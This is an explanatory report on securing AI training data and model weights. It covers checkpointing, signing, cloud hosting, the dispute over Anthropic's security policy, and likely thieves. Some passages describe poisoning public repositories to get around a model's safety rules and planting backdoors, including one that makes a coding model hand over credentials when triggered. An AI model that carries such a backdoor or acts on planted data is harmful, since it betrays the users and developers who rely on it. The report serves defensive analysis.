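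At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, after which users could get around the model's safety rules. DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data, so outsiders can't check directly how the text reached the model.

### Screening incoming data

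The most demanding screening proposal is in a draft standard for SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL5 is meant to have a plausible chance of stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would have developers hold all outside data in an isolated staging area until software has checked it for poisoned data and other hostile content and people have reviewed it.

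People can review only a tiny part of a large corpus, so checking it depends almost entirely on software. Thirty trillion tokens is roughly 22 trillion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 750,000 years to read them. Random sampling doesn't help much either. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the corpus has 30 billion of them, and 250 poisoned ones would be one in every 120 million. A reviewer who read a million random documents would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one.

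Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this software doesn't exist yet. They call reliable detection an open research problem, say the best current methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and ask for ideas. The staging area is still useful because it keeps unchecked data away from training and gives developers a place to use better detectors if someone invents them. The NSA and its partners likewise call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor".

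Banerjee and Aarne propose adding checks after training, including tests for suspicious behaviour and searches for malicious patterns in the weights. They also propose monitoring the model in use, since developers may never be certain that its training data was clean.

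## How are model weights stored and moved?

During training, a model's weights are held in the memory of the GPUs that update them. The training software regularly saves copies to drives and object storage. When training ends, the developer exports a smaller file and copies it to every server that will run the model. Unlike training data, which mostly moves only to the training cluster, weights keep moving for as long as anyone uses the model, and most moves create another full copy to protect.

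The table follows the trillion-parameter example through these stages.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPU memory, in many identical copies | 2 TB per copy, plus the optimizer's values |
| Checkpoint | server memory, then local drives, then object storage | 14 TB each |
| Release file | object storage, with an entry in a registry | 0.5 to 2 TB |
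| Serving | drives and memory of every server that runs the model | 0.5 to 2 TB per copy |
| Archive | object storage | 0.5 to 14 TB per version kept |

### Saving a checkpoint

A large model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so the software splits it into shards. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 32 chips, so a cluster of 4,000 chips can train 125 copies at once, each on different text. The copies stay identical because they combine their updates after every step, so the software needs to save only one.

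The simplest way to save is to stop training until the whole checkpoint has reached shared storage. AWS calculates that a three-minute stop every half hour would waste 9,600 chip-hours a day on that cluster, a tenth of its capacity. Developers avoid most of this by saving in tiers:

1. Each GPU copies its shard to the host's memory, meaning the ordinary memory of the server it is in. Lockwood estimates about a second for a 500 GB checkpoint. Training then resumes, but this copy disappears if the server crashes.
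2. A background program writes the copy to the server's own solid-state drives, where it survives a restart.
3. The program sends a second copy to another server's drives, in case the first server fails completely. Lockwood's version skips step 2 and writes straight to the neighbour, which takes about ten seconds, for perhaps every tenth checkpoint.
4. The program copies the finished checkpoint to object storage, where it would survive the loss of the whole cluster. Lockwood allows a minute or two for this and suggests doing it every ten minutes. AWS suggests every hour or every few hours.

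Suppose a developer wants to save the example's 14 TB checkpoint in 60 seconds, using 10,000 GPUs:

- Total speed: 14,000 GB ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 233 GB per second
- Speed per GPU: 233 GB per second ÷ 10,000 ≈ 23 MB per second

Local drives can easily manage 23 MB per second for each GPU, but that figure depends on all 10,000 GPUs sharing the work. If only the GPUs holding one copy of the model wrote to storage, say 128 of them, each would have to write 1.8 GB per second.

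The total of 233 GB per second is much harder for shared storage to handle. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 GPUs whose storage had a maximum write speed of 250 GB per second but averaged only 40 GB per second during saves. At that rate, 14 TB would take almost six minutes. Write requests spent 93% of their time in a queue because dozens of servers sent data at the same moment. Copying to object storage in the background can be done more slowly. Spread over ten minutes, the same checkpoint needs only 23 GB per second.

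Saving in the background can still slow training. With frequent saves, *FFTrainer* (2025) measured training steps that took seven times as long, because the copying competed with training for the connection between GPU and host. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) adds that the tiers help little if the first copy, out of the GPU, is slow. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, describes a negligible slowdown. Reflection runs the saving program separately from the training program, so a stuck storage system doesn't freeze training, and a save already under way can finish even if training crashes.

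### How often to save

The best interval depends mainly on how often the cluster fails. If each server fails every 1,000 days on average, a cluster of 500 will have a failure about every two days. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that, for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs.

Meta's Llama 3 training run, reported in 2024, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour.

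Engineers often choose the interval with the Young/Daly formula. Call the interval between saves T, the pause for each save δ, and the average time between failures M. The share of time lost is then roughly:

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is time spent saving. The second is time spent repeating lost work, since a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when T = √(2δM).

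Lablup applied this to Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, using data from August to December 2025. A save took about 18 seconds and training stopped abnormally every 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. The actual interval during the main phase was 133.5 minutes. This lost 2.2% of the time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval, so a poor choice doesn't matter much on a cluster of this size.

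The length of the pause for each save matters more in a large training run. At Llama 3's failure rate, a developer that had to stop training for 60 seconds per save would do best to save every 19 minutes, and would still lose about 10% of its time. With a one-second pause, the best interval drops to two and a half minutes and the loss to 1.3%.

The formula leaves out restart time, which can be the larger loss. Reflection trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days and had to recover 103 times, about once every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, but training typically took about an hour to return to nearly full speed. Reflection saved a 7.7 TB checkpoint every 250 steps, or about 15 bytes per parameter, which is close to Lockwood's rule of thumb.

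Restarting also moves far more data than saving, because every copy of the model needs the checkpoint. In AWS's example, the cluster writes 1 TB when saving but loads 125 TB when restarting. Loading all 125 TB from storage in two minutes would require over 1,000 GB per second. If a few servers read the checkpoint once and pass it on over the cluster's internal network, storage needs to supply only about 8 GB per second. Reflection loads its checkpoints in a similar way.

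In Lablup's study, storage use grew from 450 TB to 963 TB in 55 days, mostly because old checkpoints accumulated. The 523 checkpoints saved were very roughly 1.3 TB each, or about 680 TB in total, so the operators presumably deleted some and kept most. Each checkpoint contains a complete set of weights, so a thief who couldn't reach the final version might find one from the last week of training good enough.

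To delete a checkpoint completely, a developer has to find every copy, including those on local drives, neighbouring servers and backups. If it encrypted each checkpoint with a separate key, it can instead destroy that checkpoint's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any it forgot about. Unencrypted copies still have to be found and deleted.

### From checkpoint to working model

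A checkpoint contains a lot of data that a finished model doesn't need. Export software removes the optimizer's values and the high-precision copy of the weights, which cuts the example from 14 TB to 2 TB. It may then round the weights to 4 bits, which leaves 0.5 TB. It also rearranges the weights. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that weights must be converted when they move between training and inference programs, because the two divide a model between GPUs in different ways.

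The developer then typically records the release file in a registry, a database that lists each version of a model, its hash, its location and whether it has passed release tests. Serving software can look up the approved version there. The registry needs protection too, because an attacker who could edit it might get servers to load a different file without touching the original.

Next, the developer copies the file to storage near each data centre that will serve the model. Each server loads the file from there, often keeps a copy on its own drives, and moves the weights into GPU memory. The network cards in the clusters Lynn describes run at 400 gigabits per second, a speed at which 2 TB takes 40 seconds to transfer. Operators repeat the loading whenever they add servers or swap one model for another.

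If each eight-GPU server holds one copy of the weights, as with Mistral's trillion-parameter model, a service that runs on 80,000 GPUs has 10,000 copies in memory and perhaps another 10,000 on drives. Each server normally has to hold the weights in readable form while it runs the model.

Some customers want to run a closed model on their own machines, which puts copies of its weights outside the developer's buildings. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a scheme that keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The hardware still has to decrypt the weights to use them.

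### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, sends weights to the machines that generate answers before the model is even finished. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, sets out the loop:

1. Inference servers use the current weights to attempt a set of tasks.
2. The training GPUs use the scored attempts to update the weights.
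3. The training GPUs send the new weights to all the inference servers.

Inference can use most of the GPUs. Reflection's production runs, for example, used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating answers.

In RadixArk's test with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, the median step took 263 seconds. At that pace, the loop would send out new weights about 330 times a day. Each update is about 1.5 TB at 2 bytes per weight, so every inference copy would receive nearly 500 TB a day. An extra copy sent to the wrong machine inside the cluster could be hard to notice among that much legitimate traffic.

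Preparing and loading model weights often takes longer than sending them over the network. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes sending about 260 GB to six groups of inference GPUs after every step. The data transfer alone would take 0.7 seconds per receiving server, but the whole update took 15 to 18 seconds, mainly because the software had to gather, convert and load the weights.

Reflection's inference servers fetch new weights directly from the training GPUs' memory, without waiting for a saved checkpoint, and relay them to one another. Each server verifies the weights it receives before using them, and the system takes a server out of use if the check keeps failing. These checks protect the weights' integrity, at least against transfer errors. But because the weights move directly between machines, a developer can't control access to them just by guarding the files in storage.

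Newer methods send only the weights that have changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that rounding to 16 bits erases many of the changes, so an inference server that works at 16 bits already has the same values for those weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports 32 to 54 times less traffic with this approach, and up to about 100 times less with compression, with identical results. But a thief who already had an older version could presumably keep it up to date by stealing the much smaller updates.

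Developers may use the same software to train, test and serve a model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single inference system for reinforcement learning, automated tests, internal use and service to paying customers. Sharing the software is efficient, but a flaw in it could expose the weights in any of those settings.

### File formats: pickle and safetensors

For years, many developers distributed weights in pickle, the standard format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run almost any function. Opening a malicious pickle file may therefore run an attacker's code, which can steal passwords or install other software. The model may still work normally, so the victim has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

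Model-sharing websites scan uploads for this, but researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating a scan as a guarantee, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used training library, load such files in a restricted mode by default, which makes an attack harder unless the user has switched the restriction off.

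Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. The file starts with a short header that lists the name, number format, dimensions and position of each block of weights. Everything after the header is numbers. A program reads the header, finds the bytes it needs and copies them into memory.

| | Pickle | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | instructions for rebuilding Python objects | a header and numbers |
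| Can opening it run code? | yes, unless the loading program prevents it | not by design |
| Can it store other objects, such as program settings? | yes, almost any | only as text in the header |
| Can the weights contain a backdoor? | yes | yes |

Hugging Face has since donated safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*. Users still need to be careful with anything packaged with the weights, since some models include their own Python code.

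### Signing weights

A digital signature can show who made a file, which a safe format alone can't. The publisher signs a list of hashes covering every file in the release, so the user's check fails if anyone has changed even a single weight or swapped one shard for another.

A valid signature proves that the files are exactly the ones signed with the publisher's key. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, that the publisher was honest about how it trained the model, or that nobody stole the key. For example, if someone poisons the training data before the developer signs the model, the signature will still be valid.

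The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a basis for tamper-proof records of a model's history. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. But Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models and that many repositories offer little cryptographic evidence of where a model came from.

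When a model has no signature, Cisco's tool is a partial substitute. It compares two models' structure and weights, including patterns that survive further training, to judge whether they have a common origin. This can reveal that a supposedly original model is a modified copy of another, but it can't show that a copy is unaltered, so it can't rule out tampering.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies that run open-weight models. Under the guidance, companies should "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published before testing what the model does. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

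The order makes sense because tests can easily miss a backdoor. Help Net Security describes two recent demonstrations:

- ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented GPU. When the model ran inside a coding tool and saw its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials.
- Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Their attack targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned.

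A signature check would take only minutes and would catch either change if someone made it after the developer signed the model. But the guidance can't help much with a careless or hostile developer, and Microsoft and NVIDIA accept that checks before deployment won't remove every problem. They recommend continued monitoring and controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

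The developer of a closed model is both the publisher and the user of its weights, so it can require signatures at every stage and have its servers refuse to load weights without a valid one. That would stop an intruder from quietly replacing the model, but not from copying it, since a copied file works even if nobody checks its signature.

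## Whose data centres hold the weights, and who there could reach them?

Most developers of closed models keep some or all of their weights in data centres that other companies own. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also develop AI models. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Google and Meta mostly use their own data centres. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run a model, so a developer that rents depends on the host's staff, locks and software as well as its own.

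Most public information comes from contracts, product pages and investor filings. These identify the companies and sometimes the town, but rarely which models run in which building or how many copies each building holds.

### Anthropic's suppliers

The fullest account is Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except for the Google amount, which comes from an amended filing described by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

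| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs, leased as equipment | about $161 billion | five years per lease |
| Google | TPUs | at least $121 billion | 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120 billion | 2029 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $45 billion | 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $45 billion | 2033 |
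| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | about $41 billion | 2034 |

TPUs and Trainium are AI chips that Google and Amazon designed as alternatives to Nvidia's. The suppliers haven't delivered much of this capacity yet, so the table is a better guide to where Claude's weights will be in a few years than to where they are today.

Only a few sites have been named. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, lists Amazon's Project Rainier clusters and SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* adds CoreWeave and a TeraWulf site in Kentucky. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about $36 billion of debt for a separate company to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The data centres are reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. In a deal like this, one company can own the chips and another the building,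 which makes it harder to tell whose staff can touch the servers.

Anthropic has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, but outside partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. The people with physical access will therefore work for a contractor, though a contractor is less likely to have a rival model.

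The filings don't separate sites that train models from sites that serve them. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving paying customers. But Anthropic treats all its computing power as one shared pool, according to Tom's Hardware, and doesn't publish how it divides the pool. Its own software assigns work to different chips in different clouds, so the same building could train a model one month and serve customers the next. A training site is the better target for a thief because it has checkpoints and unreleased models, while a serving site needs only the finished weights of the models it serves.

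The contracts also make it harder for Anthropic to leave a host whose security it finds inadequate. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It can generally end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem, so finding better security elsewhere probably wouldn't be grounds for ending them.

SpaceX's contract is easier to end. After initial periods that finish in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, so a competitor could take back servers that had run Claude. Anthropic would have to erase any drives that held weights, or destroy the encryption keys, before returning the servers.

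### OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Less is public about OpenAI. It has also filed for a share sale, but confidentially, so the best evidence is what it and its suppliers have announced.

| Developer | Whose data centres | Training and serving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon | several suppliers do both |
| Google | its own | both, at several sites |
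| Meta | mostly its own, some rented | split not public |
| xAI | its parent company's Colossus sites | trains at Colossus, has also served through Azure |
| DeepSeek | its own cluster, perhaps others | sites for V4 not public |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | their own clouds | split not public |

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025. OpenAI then announced Stargate, a programme of new data centres with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle supplies the servers, and OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was using them for both training and inference. By then OpenAI also had contracts worth up to 22.4 billion dollars with CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 38 billion dollars of capacity from Amazon over seven years, also for training and inference. None of these announcements gives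 the number of copies of the weights or the locations where particular models run.

Google develops models, designs chips and runs a cloud, so it has the fewest outsiders to guard against. It has trained single Gemini models across several data centres at once, so even one training run can put full copies of the weights in more than one place. Google also offers a version of Gemini that runs on servers in a customer's own building, where the customer's staff have physical access to them.

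Developers that own data centres may also rent capacity from others. Meta has its own large clusters, including the ones that trained Llama 3, but in September 2025 it signed a contract worth up to 14.2 billion dollars to rent computing capacity from CoreWeave.

xAI built Colossus to train Grok. Its parent, SpaceX, is now both a developer with its own weights to protect and a landlord for Anthropic's. In May 2025 Microsoft also began hosting Grok models for Azure customers.

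Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek has described its Fire-Flyer cluster in detail but has not said where it trained V4. Alibaba and ByteDance sell cloud services and can run their models on their own machines. Where the weights are stored matters less for models that these companies publish, but it still matters for any model before its release and for the ones they keep closed, which have included some of Alibaba's largest Qwen models and ByteDance's main Doubao models.

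### Where Anthropic serves Claude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an unusually clear inventory of where customers can use each type of model:

- Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the main commercial models at the time, were available through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. So were Anthropic's older commercial models.
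- Claude Gov, a version for national security work, was in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from approved networks. Anthropic didn't monitor what they did with it.
- Models that Anthropic or its customers had adapted for particular uses were on Anthropic's service and Bedrock.
- Research models, and models that produce training data, were for internal use only.

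Anthropic sold Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 through the same four channels but protected their weights to different standards. Of the three, only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 required ASL-3 protection, Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards, which includes measures against the theft of weights.

The inventory lists the services through which customers reach a model, which aren't necessarily where the weights are stored. In April 2026 a customer complained in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026) that Claude models bought through Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while those on Bedrock and Vertex ran on Amazon's and Google's. So in February "Azure" was probably just a way to buy access to Claude, and its listing doesn't show that Microsoft's data centres held the weights.

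That changed in the summer, when Anthropic announced in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that customers could choose a version hosted on Azure. Microsoft likewise said that Azure would process the requests. Tech Monitor reports that the older arrangement is still available as "hosted on Anthropic".

Anthropic's customer guide, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, now lists 18 models. Seven of them, recent Opus and Sonnet models and two versions of Haiku, can run on Azure. The Fable and Mythos models, which include Anthropic's most capable, are available only in the version hosted on Anthropic. The reason could be security or a shortage of suitable chips. Of the three main models in the February inventory, only Haiku 4.5 can run on Azure.

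Even the label "hosted on Anthropic" identifies only who operates the service, not the building it runs in. Anthropic rents most of its infrastructure, which since November 2026 should include some from Microsoft, so the servers may belong to any of its suppliers.

### How a cloud company and its tenant divide the work

Cloud companies describe security as a responsibility they share with their customers. In general, the cloud company secures the building and the equipment, and the customer secures what it runs or stores there. The exact division depends on whether the developer rents servers and runs its own software on them, or gives the model to the cloud company's managed service.

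| Part | Rented servers | Managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and guards | cloud company | cloud company |
| Servers, drives and network | cloud company | cloud company |
| Software that separates tenants | cloud company | cloud company |
| Software that loads and runs the model | developer | cloud company |
| Encryption keys | cloud company stores them, developer decides who may use them | mainly cloud company |
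| Staff accounts and permissions | developer | cloud company, for the copies it runs |

Cloud companies usually separate customers with a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones and stops each from reading the others' memory. Large AI jobs often take up whole servers, so no other customer shares the machine. The cloud company still controls the network between servers and the firmware, the built-in software that starts the server and its components.

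Control of encryption keys is harder to divide between the developer and the cloud company. A developer can write a rule that only its inference servers may use the key to a weights file, and the cloud company's key system enforces it. Some developers may prefer to keep the key on their own equipment so they can cut off access at any time. Neither arrangement hides the weights from someone who can read the inference server's memory.

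Accounts and permissions are where tenants make many of their own mistakes, such as the link that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's files.

Claude on Azure is close to the rented-server arrangement, because Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's equipment. OpenAI's models on Azure are a managed service. InfoQ (2026) explains that Microsoft runs the inference, and that European companies often find this easier to approve because their data stays within Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's software and engineers therefore handle OpenAI's decrypted weights.

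Bedrock is also a managed service. According to Amazon's documentation, the company copies each developer's model into accounts that its Bedrock team runs and the developer can't enter. This protects customers' prompts from the developer, but it also means the developer has to rely on contracts, audits and whatever records Amazon agrees to share, because it can't check for itself who has accessed those accounts.

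### Which cloud staff could reach the weights?

Several groups at a cloud company could in principle get hold of a tenant's weights, though each would have to get past different obstacles:

- Technicians who repair servers can remove drives. If the drives are encrypted, a technician would have to read the weights from the memory of a running server, which takes special equipment and time alone with the machine. Cameras, locked racks and work orders make that harder.
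- Engineers who maintain the hypervisor or firmware could write an update that copies memory. Cloud companies normally require other engineers to review such changes, and servers reject updates without a valid signature.
- Staff who run the key and login systems could try to give themselves a tenant's permissions. Large cloud companies split this work between teams and log each change.
- Engineers on a managed service such as Bedrock are closest to the weights because their software loads them. Approval rules and logs are the main obstacles here.
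- Executives usually have no technical access, but they can give orders to people who do. They would need the cooperation, or at least the silence, of several employees.

Some companies have removed the most obvious route to the weights, an administrator login for their own staff. Amazon designed its Nitro servers without one, and the security company NCC Group, which reviewed the design at Amazon's request in 2023, found no gap that would contradict this. The design makes it much harder to log in remotely and copy a file. It offers less protection against an attacker who can physically open the server, and the main defence against such an attack is hardware that encrypts memory.

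Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds are separate from the public internet, and the people who run them need US security clearances. As a result, fewer staff can reach Claude Gov, and those who can go through more background checks, although a cleared employee can still be disloyal.

### The dispute over Anthropic's security policy

In November 2025 Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that cloud companies' access put Anthropic in breach of its own rules. Habryka runs the discussion site LessWrong. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it requires as its models become more capable. His argument had four steps:

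1. The policy promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams" and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Customers could use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so the weights were probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team could get physical access to an inference server, for example by altering entry logs or by redirecting a new Claude server to a machine it controlled.
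4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights from memory. Anthropic had itself published a paper on the protections needed to prevent this, and Habryka said most of them weren't standard in data centres.

The policy did not promise protection against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or against roughly ten other groups with resources like a state's. Habryka thought the cloud companies didn't fit the second exception, because the attack would need no newly discovered software flaws and because, if they counted, many more than ten organisations would too.

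Two Anthropic employees replied, including Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. He wrote that ASL-3 protections applied in all of Anthropic's cloud environments, without exception, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that a policy change on 14 May 2025 addressed the concern. The change excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

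Holden Karnofsky also pointed to the May change and said the policy did not cover the scenario. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at its current level. His main worry about models of that generation was misuse by individuals or small terrorist groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that risk.

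Much of the argument is about who counts as an insider. If the word covers anyone with access to a machine that processes the weights, then many cloud employees are sophisticated insiders, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping them. Habryka estimated that this definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. He thought readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky cited the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, whose definition isn't limited to employees.

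Karnofsky also said he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had *authorised* access to the weights. That suggests a narrower definition of an insider, as someone who has permission to access the weights and not just a way to reach the machine. Fewer people would then count as insiders, but most technicians and executives would again be among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic had strong protection against partners' staff who could touch the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, though he wasn't sure of the technical details. Habryka still thought a physical attack would succeed.

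Anthropic can therefore defend its compliance using either definition. Under the broad one it keeps its promise, but the promise is much weaker than it looks. The narrow one makes the promise strong, but it requires Anthropic to be able to stop an attacker who has physical possession of the server, and Anthropic hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check whether it can.

Habryka makes a good case that the policy was unclear, and Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise it. The evidence that anyone could carry out the theft is weaker. It rests on general knowledge of hardware attacks, since neither side described the servers that run Claude. Habryka also considered Microsoft's security worse than Amazon's or Google's, but this point was probably premature because Claude in Foundry didn't yet run on Azure.

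The February 2026 risk report leaves the question open. It still lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers, and still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", without saying whose employees they are. It does say that stopping such insiders would take more investment in security than Anthropic has made so far.

Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt to steal the weights worth the risk within a year, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. All three companies have invested in Anthropic and use its models. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon once reported a quarterly gain of 12.3 billion dollars, mainly from its Anthropic shares, so it would have a lot to lose if a theft became public.

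SpaceX, whose contracts with Anthropic came after this exchange, is a harder case because it develops a competing model and Forlini doesn't name it among Anthropic's investors. The legal and commercial risks of being caught stealing the weights would still be severe. But a host can also learn useful things without stealing anything. Anthropic's S-1 warns that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into the company's business and computing needs, which they could use to compete with it.

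### Open weights need a different kind of protection

Unlike a closed model's host, Hugging Face exists to give the files to anyone who asks. A publisher can require users to log in and accept terms first, but that doesn't stop them from passing the files on. Other sites also host copies. Alibaba's ModelScope, for example, has many of the same Chinese models and is easier to reach from China. If Hugging Face deleted Kimi K3, the copies on other sites and on users' drives would still work.

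A dishonest employee at Hugging Face would gain nothing by copying these weights, but could do harm by changing them. Someone who downloads from a mirror should therefore check the developer's signature or, if there isn't one, compare the files' hashes with ones the developer published elsewhere.

An open model that has been trained further on private data may have to be kept secret. If a hospital trains one on its patients' records, for example, the new weights may reveal some of that information. If the hospital then runs the model on rented servers, it has the same problem with cloud staff as Anthropic does, but probably has less power to negotiate and fewer people to check the arrangements.

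## Who might steal weights, and has it happened?

Cloud staff, criminals, rival companies, foreign intelligence services and the developer's own employees might all have motives to steal a closed model's weights. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a closed frontier model. But people who had permission to hold weights have leaked them, and employees and intruders have taken other secrets from AI companies.

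### What a thief would gain and still lack

The main gain from stealing weights is a capable model without the cost of training it. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would have bought at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words.

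A thief would also escape the developer's safeguards, some immediately and others later. Account bans, filters and monitoring run on the developer's systems, so a stolen copy would not have them. According to CBS News, Anthropic was able to ban people whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development partly because it oversees the system they were using. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that other safeguards are in the weights themselves. A stolen model would therefore still refuse some requests until the thief trained that behaviour out of it, as users have done with thousands of open models.

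*AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That seems high for the weights of a released model, since Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Someone who wants a fairly good model without rules can download one legally. Theft makes more sense for a rival developer or a state that wants the lead closed models still have, or for anyone who wants a model its developer has decided not to release.

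The thief would still need computing power. A single copy might run on one or a few servers, but serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents would take many more. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes criminal and state-linked groups that steal computing power by breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own AI models there at the victims' expense. One case involved a Chinese cyber-espionage group.

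To run the weights, a thief would also need software that matches the model's architecture (how its layers fit together). RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The tools that let a commercial model search the web or run code are separate programs, which the thief would have to steal or rebuild.

A single theft gives the thief only one version of a model. The developer will keep training better ones, and a thief who has lost access would need chips, data and skilled staff to match them.

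### The 38 ways in

Most discussion of weight security uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND found real cases of most of them, usually against targets other than AI companies.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The LastPass breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. |
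| Using stolen logins | 4 | Hackers entered Dropbox in 2012 with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn. |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | The SolarWinds attackers forged the codes that prove a user has logged in to Microsoft's cloud. |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Attackers took Uber's user data from backups that were less secure than the main database. |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in Ray, a program for running AI jobs on many machines, let attackers compromise models. |
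| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Malicious software has crossed into networks with no internet connection on USB sticks. |
| Physical access | 7 | People posing as night cleaners put devices that record typing on a London bank's computers. |
| Supply chain | 3 | Thieves reached the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 for passing military information to China for bribes. |

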